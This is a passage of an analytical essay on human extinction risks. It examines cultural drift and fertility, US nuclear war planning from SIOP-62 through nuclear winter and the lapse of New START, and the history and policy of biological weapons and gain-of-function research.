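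The argument's main weakness is that it relies on one species whose fate is still unknown. If humanity lasts another million years, the same facts will look like a dangerous early period that it survived. Klotz admits that the record is short, that we see only the ancient lineages that happened to survive, and that people can pass on knowledge about dangers much faster than genes can change.

His comparison is also unfair to humans because it compares one species with large groups of species. Most species of horseshoe crab and shark have died out, and a typical mammal species lasts only about a million years. A fairer comparison for sharks would be mammals as a whole, which have existed for around 200 million years.

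Klotz goes further and says that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. Hamilton's model and the bacterial experiments count against this, because a driving chromosome or rapid sugar consumption can destroy a population without any intelligence. The scale of the threat seems new with humans, who might be able to make the whole planet uninhabitable for themselves, rather than just poisoning a flask as *Paenibacillus* can.

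Klotz says the most compelling objection to his argument is that intelligence could prevent extinction. He answers that people seem to create extinction risks faster than they learn to control them. Even if that has been true so far, it doesn't mean the gap must keep growing.

### When cultures stop competing

The American economist Robin Hanson worries that there is too little selection between groups. For most of history, he argues, there were many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to lose ground to others. Villages have since merged into nations, whose elites now share a similar culture. Peace and wealth also let a society keep harmful customs longer before it collapses. Customs change quickly, partly because people admire activists who change them, but selection no longer removes the bad changes. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and sees very low fertility as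 its clearest symptom.

Fertility has fallen. South Korea's rate in 2023 was 0.72 children per woman, below the 2.1 or so needed to keep its population steady. If the whole world settled at 1.4, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before, and the population would fall from eight billion to zero in 57 generations, or about 1,600 years.

That outcome requires everyone to behave alike for all that time. If instead 1 per cent of people belonged to communities that doubled in size every generation, while the rest of the population shrank by a third each generation, the world's population would fall to about 36 per cent of its present size after four generations and then start to grow. In the fifth generation, the growing communities would outnumber everyone else. The Amish in North America have been doubling roughly every 20 years. The calculation assumes that children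 keep their parents' customs, and many might not. Still, low fertility is unusually easy for selection to correct, because the people who don't share it have more children.

Hanson expects our civilisation to decline and others with different values to replace it, which would not be extinction. His claim that fertility is falling because selection between cultures has weakened is harder to assess, because contraception, the cost of housing and women's education could also explain the fall. The world also still has many rival cultures, including several powerful states with very different ideas about how people should live.

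### From microbes to people

People can notice a harmful trend long before it kills them. Suppose one man in 1,000 had a Y chromosome like the one in Hamilton's model. With two children per woman, the same arithmetic would leave less than one woman in the world after 19 generations, or about 500 years. But doctors would notice centuries earlier that some families had only sons, and couples could use genetic tests to avoid passing the chromosome on. Hamilton's result depends on females being unable to avoid carriers, and that would no longer be true.

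Some bacteria have a limited equivalent of this ability. Ratzke and colleagues mention several species of *Burkholderia* whose cells sense how crowded they are and change their metabolism in time to avoid killing themselves. Mutants that lack this sense die. But selection can produce such a response, or an immune system, only against dangers that recur and leave survivors.

Humans have also lost much of the protection that separate groups provide. When an ancient society collapsed, its neighbours could resettle the land, as Hamilton's immigrants did. Today trade and travel connect almost everyone, and there is no other human population to resettle the Earth.

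Foresight also doesn't remove the reason to compete. An article in TheScienceBreaker compares the bacteria's behaviour with human pollution, which continues although people know the consequences. A cell that ate slowly would leave more sugar for its neighbours, just as a Grand Banks crew that fished less would have left more cod for other boats.

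## What nuclear war planners aimed at

Military officers have probably come closest to planning for human extinction. In 1961 the United States had a war plan that would have killed hundreds of millions of people, and the officers responsible for it could tell the president roughly how many. They said the plan would prevent a war, or win one that had already begun. Whether they were still aiming at mass death depends on whether a threat counts as an aim, and on how much they knew and cared about the consequences.

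### The security dilemma

A state that buys weapons only to defend itself can still frighten its neighbours, who see the weapons but not its intentions. If they buy weapons too, the first state takes this as proof of hostility and buys more. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this the *security dilemma*. It could produce much of what Thompson called "exterminism" even if nobody profited from the arms race.

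In the race between A and B, each rival gained by working fast whatever the other did, but in a security dilemma, each state would prefer that both stay unarmed. Suppose a state values that outcome at 4, being the only one to arm at 3, both arming at 2, and being the only one unarmed at 0. If it thinks the other will stay unarmed with probability p, the expected value of staying unarmed is 4p and that of arming is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Staying unarmed is better only if p is above two-thirds. If each state puts p at 60 per cent, both will arm, even though both would prefer that neither did.

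In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. By then the United States was committed to building hundreds of its own. The Soviet Union, which was behind, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the same weapons serve for both. A missile that can retaliate against a city may also be able to destroy an enemy missile before it is launched, so each side must fear a surprise attack. That fear weakens if neither side could win by striking first. According to Burr (2023), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara rejected an Air Force proposal in 1962 for a force capable of such a first strike. About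 100 Soviet missiles would have survived the strike and could have killed roughly 50 million Americans.

### SIOP-62

Before 1960, the American armed services planned their nuclear attacks separately and often chose the same targets. A joint staff in Nebraska then wrote a single plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), which took effect in April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) uses declassified documents to describe the plan's two main options. If the United States struck first because it expected an attack, it would send more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. If it was answering a surprise attack, the forces on alert would send 1,706 weapons to 725 targets.

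The targets included nuclear forces, government and military headquarters, and well over a hundred cities. Daniel Ellsberg, who was then advising the Defense Department on nuclear planning and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalls in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009) that the target list was the same however the war began. He writes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, thought nuclear war would most likely begin with an American first strike, after fighting with ordinary weapons had escalated. The plan would destroy China's large cities even if China had taken no part in the war, and the head of the Marine Corps objected.

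The planners assigned so many weapons partly because they wanted to be nearly certain of destroying their targets. According to Unredacted (2011), they wanted to be 95 per cent sure of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States. If each weapon has a 75 per cent chance of success, two weapons give 1 − 0.25², or about 94 per cent, so the planner adds a third, which gives 98 per cent. The planner need not want to kill more people, but the third weapon could increase the fallout by half. The plan's standards required three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, although a single weapon of about 22 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki itself.

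### How many people would have died

In the spring of 1961 Ellsberg drafted a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in President Kennedy's name, asking how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. He expected the Joint Chiefs to have no answer, but they promptly sent a graph that started at 275 million deaths and rose to 325 million after six months, as people died of injuries and fallout.

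Asked a second question, about other countries, they estimated about 100 million more deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries such as Finland and India. Ellsberg puts the total at roughly 600 million, about a fifth of everyone then alive. None of these figures included deaths from Soviet retaliation.

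Burr points out that researchers have not found the document with the 600 million figure. But a declassified Joint Chiefs report on the Berlin crisis, from June 1961, estimated 108 million deaths in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. The journalist Fred Kaplan found a higher figure in Navy papers that officials briefly opened in 1981.

| Estimate of deaths from a full attack | Soviet Union and China | Worldwide |
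|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs' report, June 1961 | 212 million | – |
| Kaplan's notes on Navy papers | 285 million | – |
| Ellsberg's recollection | 275 to 325 million | About 600 million |

Kaplan's notes also list 40 million injured. If they all died, Kaplan's total would be 325 million, the same as Ellsberg's six-month figure, though this could be a coincidence. The other evidence therefore supports Ellsberg fairly well on the Soviet Union and China, but his worldwide total relies on his memory.

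### Whether mass killing was an aim

The planners' stated objectives were to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces and headquarters and to do a set amount of damage to its cities and industry. They wanted the United States to end the war in a stronger position than its enemies. A secret 1958 study concluded that after a war that killed 50 million Americans and 196 million people in the communist countries, the "balance of strength" would still favour the United States.

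Bratman's tests can show whether the deaths were a means to this. Like Strategic Bomber, an officer who wanted to destroy an airfield could be glad if the nearby town had emptied. But a threat to kill people loses force if they can escape. In the 1970s some American strategists warned that Soviet civil defence might save so many people that the threat of retaliation would no longer work. They had the same reason as Terror Bomber to object to an evacuation. The superpowers had also agreed in 1972 to leave nearly all their cities without defences against missiles.

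A later version of the plan went further. Under one option, the United States would have destroyed the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents. A military review in 1964 proposed measuring success mainly by how many people died. If leaders had carried out a plan like that, the deaths in Soviet cities would have been intended. In Ellsberg's account, fallout from attacks on submarine bases at Leningrad would have wiped out the Finns. Those deaths would have been a side effect, because American planners would have lost nothing if the wind had blown the fallout elsewhere.

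Even the planners who wanted to kill people saw no purpose in killing everyone. In 1968 the Defense Department estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. Another 400 would kill 22 million more people but destroy only another 1 per cent of industry. McNamara used such figures to argue against buying more weapons, whereas someone who aimed at extinction would have wanted the extra deaths. SIOP-62 also reserved no forces for pursuing survivors.

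A threat also differs from a plan to kill in that it succeeds if nobody has to carry it out. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles, had the motto "Peace Is Our Profession", and by that standard every year without a war was a success. This defence applies to SIOP-62 as a threat of retaliation, but it is weaker for an American first strike, which would have killed hundreds of millions of people before any Soviet nuclear weapon had exploded.

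### What the planners knew

The estimates of deaths were too low. Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar, showed in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American planners calculated the damage from blast but left out the damage from fire. Ellsberg, citing her work, writes that a firestorm would reach two to five times as far from the explosion as the blast damage. At twice the distance, it would cover four times the area. He thinks a realistic estimate for the 1961 plan would have been a billion deaths or more.

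Planners left fire out of their damage calculations because it is harder to predict than blast. Blast depends mainly on the size of the weapon and the distance to the target, while fire also depends on the weather and on what the buildings contain. For an officer who has to guarantee that a target will be destroyed, ignoring fire is cautious, because he doesn't count on damage that might not happen. But if he uses the same calculation to estimate deaths, he will underestimate them. Ignoring fire also leads him to assign extra weapons to buildings that would have burned down anyway.

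Eden attributes the omission of fire damage to organisational habits. The military had studied blast closely since the Second World War, so it had the staff and methods to predict blast damage and kept working on that. Researchers had developed a way to predict fire damage by the early 1990s, but the military chose not to adopt it.

Ignorance does not fully explain this, because in 1959 an adviser to President Eisenhower listed fire among the main causes of death. A 1969 government study acknowledged that it had underestimated deaths by counting only those from blast. According to the National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022), official estimates regularly contained this kind of error.

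The prospect of nuclear war also disturbed the presidents. Eisenhower said that SIOP-62 "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", though he had approved the work on it and left it to his successor. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes a July 1961 briefing at which Kennedy heard that a Soviet surprise attack would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright. He is said to have remarked afterwards, "And we call ourselves the human race." Nixon, Carter and Reagan all asked for less destructive options, but Burr finds that into the 1980s the planning staff still produced options that needed large numbers of weapons. The staff's goals could therefore differ from those of the president they served, which is consistent with List and Pettit's theory of group agents.

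### Nuclear winter

Nobody in 1961 seems to have foreseen what the smoke from burning cities might do to the climate. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982, and in December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published the first detailed study of what they called "nuclear winter". By then the United States had had plans like SIOP-62 for more than twenty years.

The danger comes mostly from soot. A very large fire can carry it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within weeks. Sunlight heats the soot, so it rises further and stays up for years. Less light reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops fail in countries that no bomb has hit. Later studies in the 1980s predicted less extreme cold than the first study had, but they still predicted a disaster for farming.

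The global effect of smoke from nuclear fires is the clearest unforeseen side effect in the history of nuclear weapons. Planners had left fire out of their calculations, so their work gave them no reason to ask where the smoke would go. Even scientists who looked for global effects missed it. A 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences examined dust and damage to the ozone layer, but not smoke.

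After 1983, leaders who kept the same plans could no longer say they didn't know about the risk of a global famine, because scientists had described it to them. Mikhail Gorbachev later said the research had influenced him, although he also had economic and political reasons for reducing the Soviet arsenal.

### Famine and the question of extinction

The best-known recent estimate comes from Lili Xia, Alan Robock and their colleagues, who combined models of climate, crops and fishing in 2022. In their worst case, the United States and Russia explode 4,400 warheads, and the fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. More than five billion people die by the end of the second year, nearly all from hunger. Over a billion survive, and Australia and New Zealand are among the countries best able to feed themselves.

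Scientists disagree most about how much soot would get that high. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a small war between India and Pakistan. It found that only about a twentieth of the soot rose above 12 kilometres, too little to cool the climate much. Robock and his colleagues replied that the team had modelled a suburb with far less to burn than a dense Asian city. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that researchers at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt nuclear winter, while university researchers have tended to predict it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their researchers' views, but admits that neither side has been politically neutral.

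Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee thought that plausible nuclear wars today would be much smaller than those studied in the 1980s. Its largest scenario used 2,000 warheads, all in the Northern Hemisphere, and assumed that each country would keep about half its stockpile. The committee recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

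The committee ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout, and did not calculate the consequences of any particular war. It therefore did not estimate how many people would starve or whether anyone would survive. It was cautious mainly because the uncertainties build up from one step to the next. Suppose the amount of soot in the stratosphere is calculated by multiplying five quantities, such as the area burned and the fuel per unit of area. If each could be half or twice its best estimate, the result could be anywhere from 1/32 to 32 times the best estimate. According to Ross, a United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

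Even the worst published estimate leaves some survivors, so something else would have to kill them for humanity to go extinct. Even Ellsberg, who called the American arsenal a "doomsday machine", thought that it "wasn't likely to kill every last human", according to an extract from his book in WTTW's *Daniel Ellsberg Reveals Secrets of America’s ‘Doomsday Machine’* (2017). But the models cover only the first years after a war and leave out much of what might follow, such as wars over food or epidemics among starving people, so they cannot rule out extinction.

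### Machines that promise to retaliate

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a doomsday machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A state would build enough nuclear devices to kill everyone on Earth and connect them to a computer. The computer would set them off if, for example, five nuclear weapons exploded over the state's territory, and nobody could stop it. Kahn thought the machine would be a cheap and frightening deterrent, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone. Ellsberg pointed out in an interview with Democracy Now! that SIOP-62, unlike Kahn's machine, was a plan for weapons that already existed.

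Kahn's machine is the hardest case for the side-effect view, because its owners could not call the deaths a by-product. Its engineers would have to work out how to kill everyone and reject any design that left survivors, which would meet two of Bratman's three tests. But the owners would fail the third, because if the machine never went off, they would have what they wanted and no reason to try again. They would also switch it off if their rivals disarmed. They would aim to prevent an attack, and would intend extinction only if that failed.

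The philosopher Gregory Kavka explored this kind of conditional intention in 1978. A state may have a good reason to intend to retaliate, because the intention deters its enemies, yet have no good reason to retaliate once they have attacked. A human leader might then relent, and Kahn's machine is meant to make that impossible. If it went off, it would kill everyone even though its purpose, deterrence, had already failed.

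Such a machine would be a terrible choice even if it worked well. Suppose a state without one has a 10 per cent chance of a war that would kill 200 million people, which amounts to 20 million expected deaths. A machine that would kill eight billion people would cause fewer expected deaths only if its chance of going off, including through faulty sensors and programming errors, were below 0.25 per cent.

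The Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, the decision to retaliate would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the military kept people in the system.

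Perimeter was a means of attacking the United States, not of killing everyone. It was secret, so it could hardly have deterred the Americans. One of its developers, Valery Yarynich, said it was supposed to calm Soviet leaders. If they knew retaliation was certain, they could wait to see whether a warning was real instead of launching at once. That would make an accidental war less likely, provided the sensors worked and the officers in the bunker made no mistakes.

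### A false alarm

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems can interact in unexpected ways, and the systems are "tightly coupled", which means that one step follows another too quickly for people to work out what has gone wrong. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

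On 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from Soviet submarines, and seconds later many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But screens elsewhere showed different numbers, and the radars and satellites had detected nothing, so the officers on duty cancelled the alert.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. The warning centre in Colorado constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same form as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some zeros into twos. These tests were a safety measure, and Sagan argues that each safeguard adds another part that can fail. Nobody in either country wanted a war that night, but a missile from a submarine could have reached some American bases in about ten minutes.

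Ellsberg had found a similar problem in the Pacific twenty years earlier. Eisenhower had secretly allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington during a crisis, so that the United States could still respond after an attack destroyed the capital. But the link between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day for ordinary reasons. If it had failed during a crisis over Taiwan, a commander might have concluded that Washington had been destroyed.

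More optimistic researchers can answer that in 1980 the separate sensors exposed the error and the officers waited. But officers had to make such judgements correctly many times. A Senate investigation found that in 18 months of 1979 and 1980, they met 147 times to judge whether a signal might be a real threat. If one such meeting in 10,000 ended in error, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 1 per cent a year.

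### Whether deterrence has prevented war

The case for nuclear weapons is that the great powers have not fought a major war against each other since 1945. They had fought two in the previous 31 years, and the second killed about 60 million people. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed away from their demands, largely because they feared nuclear war. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz concluded that nuclear weapons make leaders careful, since even a badly mistaken leader can see that nobody would win such a war.

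Trade, the memory of two world wars, and luck could also explain the long peace. The statistician Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before researchers could be confident that large wars had become less common. But the threat of losing every major city probably made some difference to leaders' decisions.

Even if deterrence has worked, its value depends on how many people would die if it failed. Suppose that without nuclear weapons a war like the Second World War would happen every 50 years, killing an average of 1.2 million people a year, and that deterrence prevents all such wars. If a nuclear war would kill 200 million people, deterrence saves lives on balance as long as the yearly chance of such a war is below 0.6 per cent. If it would kill five billion, the chance has to be below 0.024 per cent, or about 1 in 4,000. If the researchers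 who predict a nuclear winter are right, deterrence was a much worse bet than its founders could have known.

### After New START

For more than fifty years, treaties eased the security dilemma by limiting American and Russian weapons and letting each side check the other's. The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), it had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

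Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer, because he wanted a new treaty that included China. China refused to join. Its arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, but it was still far smaller than the other two. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives estimates of about 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, with about 1,700 of them deployed, and a forecast of about 1,000 for China by 2030. (The deployed figure could exceed the treaty limit legally, because New START counted each bomber as carrying only one warhead.)

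A third large arsenal makes agreement harder even if all three countries want only to be safe. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wants as many as the United States, no set of numbers will satisfy both unless China has none. Russia wants a new treaty to cover Britain and France.

The American and Russian armed forces agreed in February to restore high-level contacts, which might help them clear up a false alarm. Negotiations on a treaty made no progress. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

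On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the declaration as a repeat of what Reagan and Gorbachev said in 1985. But Reagan and Gorbachev followed their statement with a treaty that let inspectors watch the missiles being destroyed. A country planning an attack could sign the Shenzhen declaration as easily as a peaceful country could, so it gives the others little reason to feel safer. At the beginning of December, New START still had no successor.

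## How engineered pathogens become a danger

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons altogether, unlike nuclear weapons, which some countries can keep legally. More than 180 countries have joined the convention, but it has no inspectors. People who worry about engineered pathogens disagree about whether the main danger is someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, or the states, laboratories and researchers who handle dangerous germs for ordinary reasons. Terrorists have done little damage with germs so far, and even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, failed in its attempts. Governments and laboratories have a much longer record of causing harm with germs.

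### The Soviet programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators had dropped a ban on research and a system of inspections from the original British draft, so other countries had no reliable way to catch the Soviet Union cheating. The Soviet programme eventually employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, according to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025).

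The weapons were for a major war, and several factories were ready to make thousands of tons of them within a year of an order. Leitenberg points out that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, so the targets must have been China, Europe and NATO forces there. Nobody has found a plan to kill everyone, and the Soviet Union had good reason not to want one, since it shared a continent with its targets. But the programme included smallpox, which spreads from person to person and could have crossed back over the Soviet border. By Bratman's tests, deaths beyond the enemy would have been a side effect, since the planners would have been glad if the disease had stopped at the front line.

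One motive was distrust. According to Davis's *Nuclear Blindness*, the Soviet Union did not believe the Americans would be so foolish as to give up germ weapons and regarded the treaty as a "worthless piece of paper". American agencies had encouraged this distrust by using a double agent to pass on false reports of a secret programme. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested in 2012 that such stories might have led to the huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax (Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012)). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with Soviet officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be right if the false reports influenced what the Soviet programme made but not whether it existed.

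### Careers and secrecy

The programme grew just as some Soviet officers were losing interest in it, which distrust does not explain. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a faction in the Defence Ministry that thought the country's growing nuclear arsenal made germ weapons unnecessary. A general who had run the programme since the 1950s disagreed and found an ally in Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo.

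Soviet biology was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up, and Zilinskas thinks he saw the military as the quickest source of money. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas admits that the remark may be apocryphal. But several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons and used them to gain power and fund the researchers he favoured. If so, he would presumably have taken the money for medicines had anyone offered it. The military's records are still secret, so this account relies heavily on the memories of civilian scientists.

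Secrecy made it hard for anyone lower down to object. Smithson describes how most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs. The best were later told that their work had a military use, but only as a defence against an American programme. At the next level of clearance they learned that the weapons were for attack, and even then few knew everything their own institute did. One scientist vomited within minutes of learning what the work was for. Staff got good pay, access to special shops and the chance of awards, and many who objected to the work believed they could not safely leave. This is an extreme form of Dennis Thompson's problem of many hands, because the programme's leaders deliberately kept the people who did the work from understanding it.

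### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over part of the city. One missed step in a routine job caused the release, without any of the complicated interactions that Charles Perrow studied.

Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) puts the death toll at 68 or more. Witnesses claimed about 105, and some early reports gave a figure of a thousand. Nobody can settle the number because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

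The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The story persuaded Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, who told the US Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and changed his mind. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching south from the plant. Animals had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

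Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian branch, told PBS Frontline that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That is hard to reconcile with Meselson's estimate that the plant released no more than a gram of spores, although American weapons experts thought it must have released pounds. Either way, the outbreak would have ended by itself, because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person.

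The programme's leaders aimed to keep producing anthrax, but nobody ordered these deaths, which did nothing for the programme. Boris Yeltsin, then the region's party chief, later said that the defence minister had received an order to scrap the plant, and that the work had moved elsewhere. After the accident, the Soviet Union built a new factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

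### How the lie protected the programme

In October 1989 the director of one of the programme's institutes defected to Britain, and Soviet officials had to decide how much to admit. Memos published by Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show how their earlier denials limited what they could say. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that it was investigating Sverdlovsk, and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every previous statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the proposal, blaming "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

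Officials also lied to one another, which makes it hard to say what Mikhail Gorbachev knew. Smithson writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan for new germ weapons in early 1987. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role unclear until May 1990, when a colleague sent him a misleading summary. Leitenberg has no doubt that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme when he denied its existence to American and British leaders.

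Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed and promised to end it, but he left the officers who ran it in their jobs. Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Exxon also hid what it knew about global warming, but outsiders could measure the temperature themselves, whereas they could not inspect these laboratories.

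### The influenza that came back

In 1977, a type of influenza that had disappeared from humans twenty years earlier began spreading around the world, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to it before. Influenza viruses change constantly, but this one was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, most likely because someone had kept it in a freezer. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) conclude in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* that its return was probably not natural.

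Rozo and Gronvall consider three ways the 1977 flu virus could have got out: a laboratory accident, a trial of a live vaccine, or a deliberate release as a weapon. They don't think the evidence can settle which one happened. The American microbiologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that the virus was thought to have come from vaccine trials in the Far East, in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. ScienceAlert traces his statement to private conversations with China's leading influenza expert, so it is hearsay, though from an informed source. A deliberate release seems least likely to me, because the disease was fairly mild and most older adults were already immune.

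If a vaccine trial or a laboratory caused the pandemic, it resulted from efforts to prevent one. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) starts with a small outbreak of swine influenza among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in early 1976. The outbreak died out by itself, but the United States launched a national vaccination campaign, and laboratories in many countries began working on related viruses.

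The dispute over the virus's origin was political from the beginning, because a laboratory leak would have embarrassed China or the Soviet Union. Pielke writes in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate* that the World Health Organization ruled out a leak as early as January 1978, and a year later suggested that the virus might have come from chickens. He also attributes the 2009 pandemic to the virus's descendants, but the 2009 virus came from pigs and replaced those descendants.

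### Research meant to prevent pandemics

Laboratory accidents have continued. Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox in 1978, a year after the last natural case. She caught it in the building where she worked, which housed a smallpox laboratory. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists accidents in weapons programmes, infections during research, and pathogens sent out under the wrong label. Many experts accept that covid-19 might have started with an accident at a Wuhan laboratory, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) notes, but nobody has established where it came from.

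The fiercest argument is about "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. Many such experiments are harmless, but the disputed ones could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States independently announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. After an outcry, influenza researchers paused such work for about a year.

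Supporters say these experiments help the world prepare. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, reports that many virologists see them as an invaluable source of knowledge about future pandemics. The ferret studies showed that bird flu could become a threat to people, which some experts had doubted. They also gave health officials some idea of which changes to watch for. Critics, including other microbiologists, answer that viruses may evolve differently in nature and that vaccine makers can work without such results.

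The two sides also disagree enormously about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, estimated that his own laboratory would start less than one pandemic in billions of years.

Suppose the research has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that would kill 20 million people. That is 2,000 expected deaths a year. If natural pandemics kill 20 million people every 50 years, or 400,000 a year on average, the research would have to prevent 0.5 per cent of those deaths to offset that. The research could be worthwhile, but the researchers are badly placed to judge. They get the publications, the grants and the credit for being first, while nearly all of the 20 million dead would be strangers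 to them. Even if every scientist wants to save lives, the risk is an externality, like a factory's pollution.

Funders can change these incentives, and the US government has tried several times. It stopped paying for some of this work in 2014 and started again in 2017 with extra reviews. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The order also called for a pause on such research in the US until the White House science office wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal money for life-science research for up to five years. That summer the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The science office missed its September deadline, so researchers still didn't know exactly which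 experiments the government considered dangerous.

Vague rules can hinder research. Scientists told Undark that earlier policies had delayed or discouraged even low-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses. Cutting off federal money also has little effect on a private company or foreign government that pays for its own research.

### Malice and the help it needs

The clearest recent case of malice also involved a laboratory. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove he was the sender. Investigators suspected he wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had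 worked on. If they were right, the attacker had a career motive and got his materials and skills from a programme meant to protect people.

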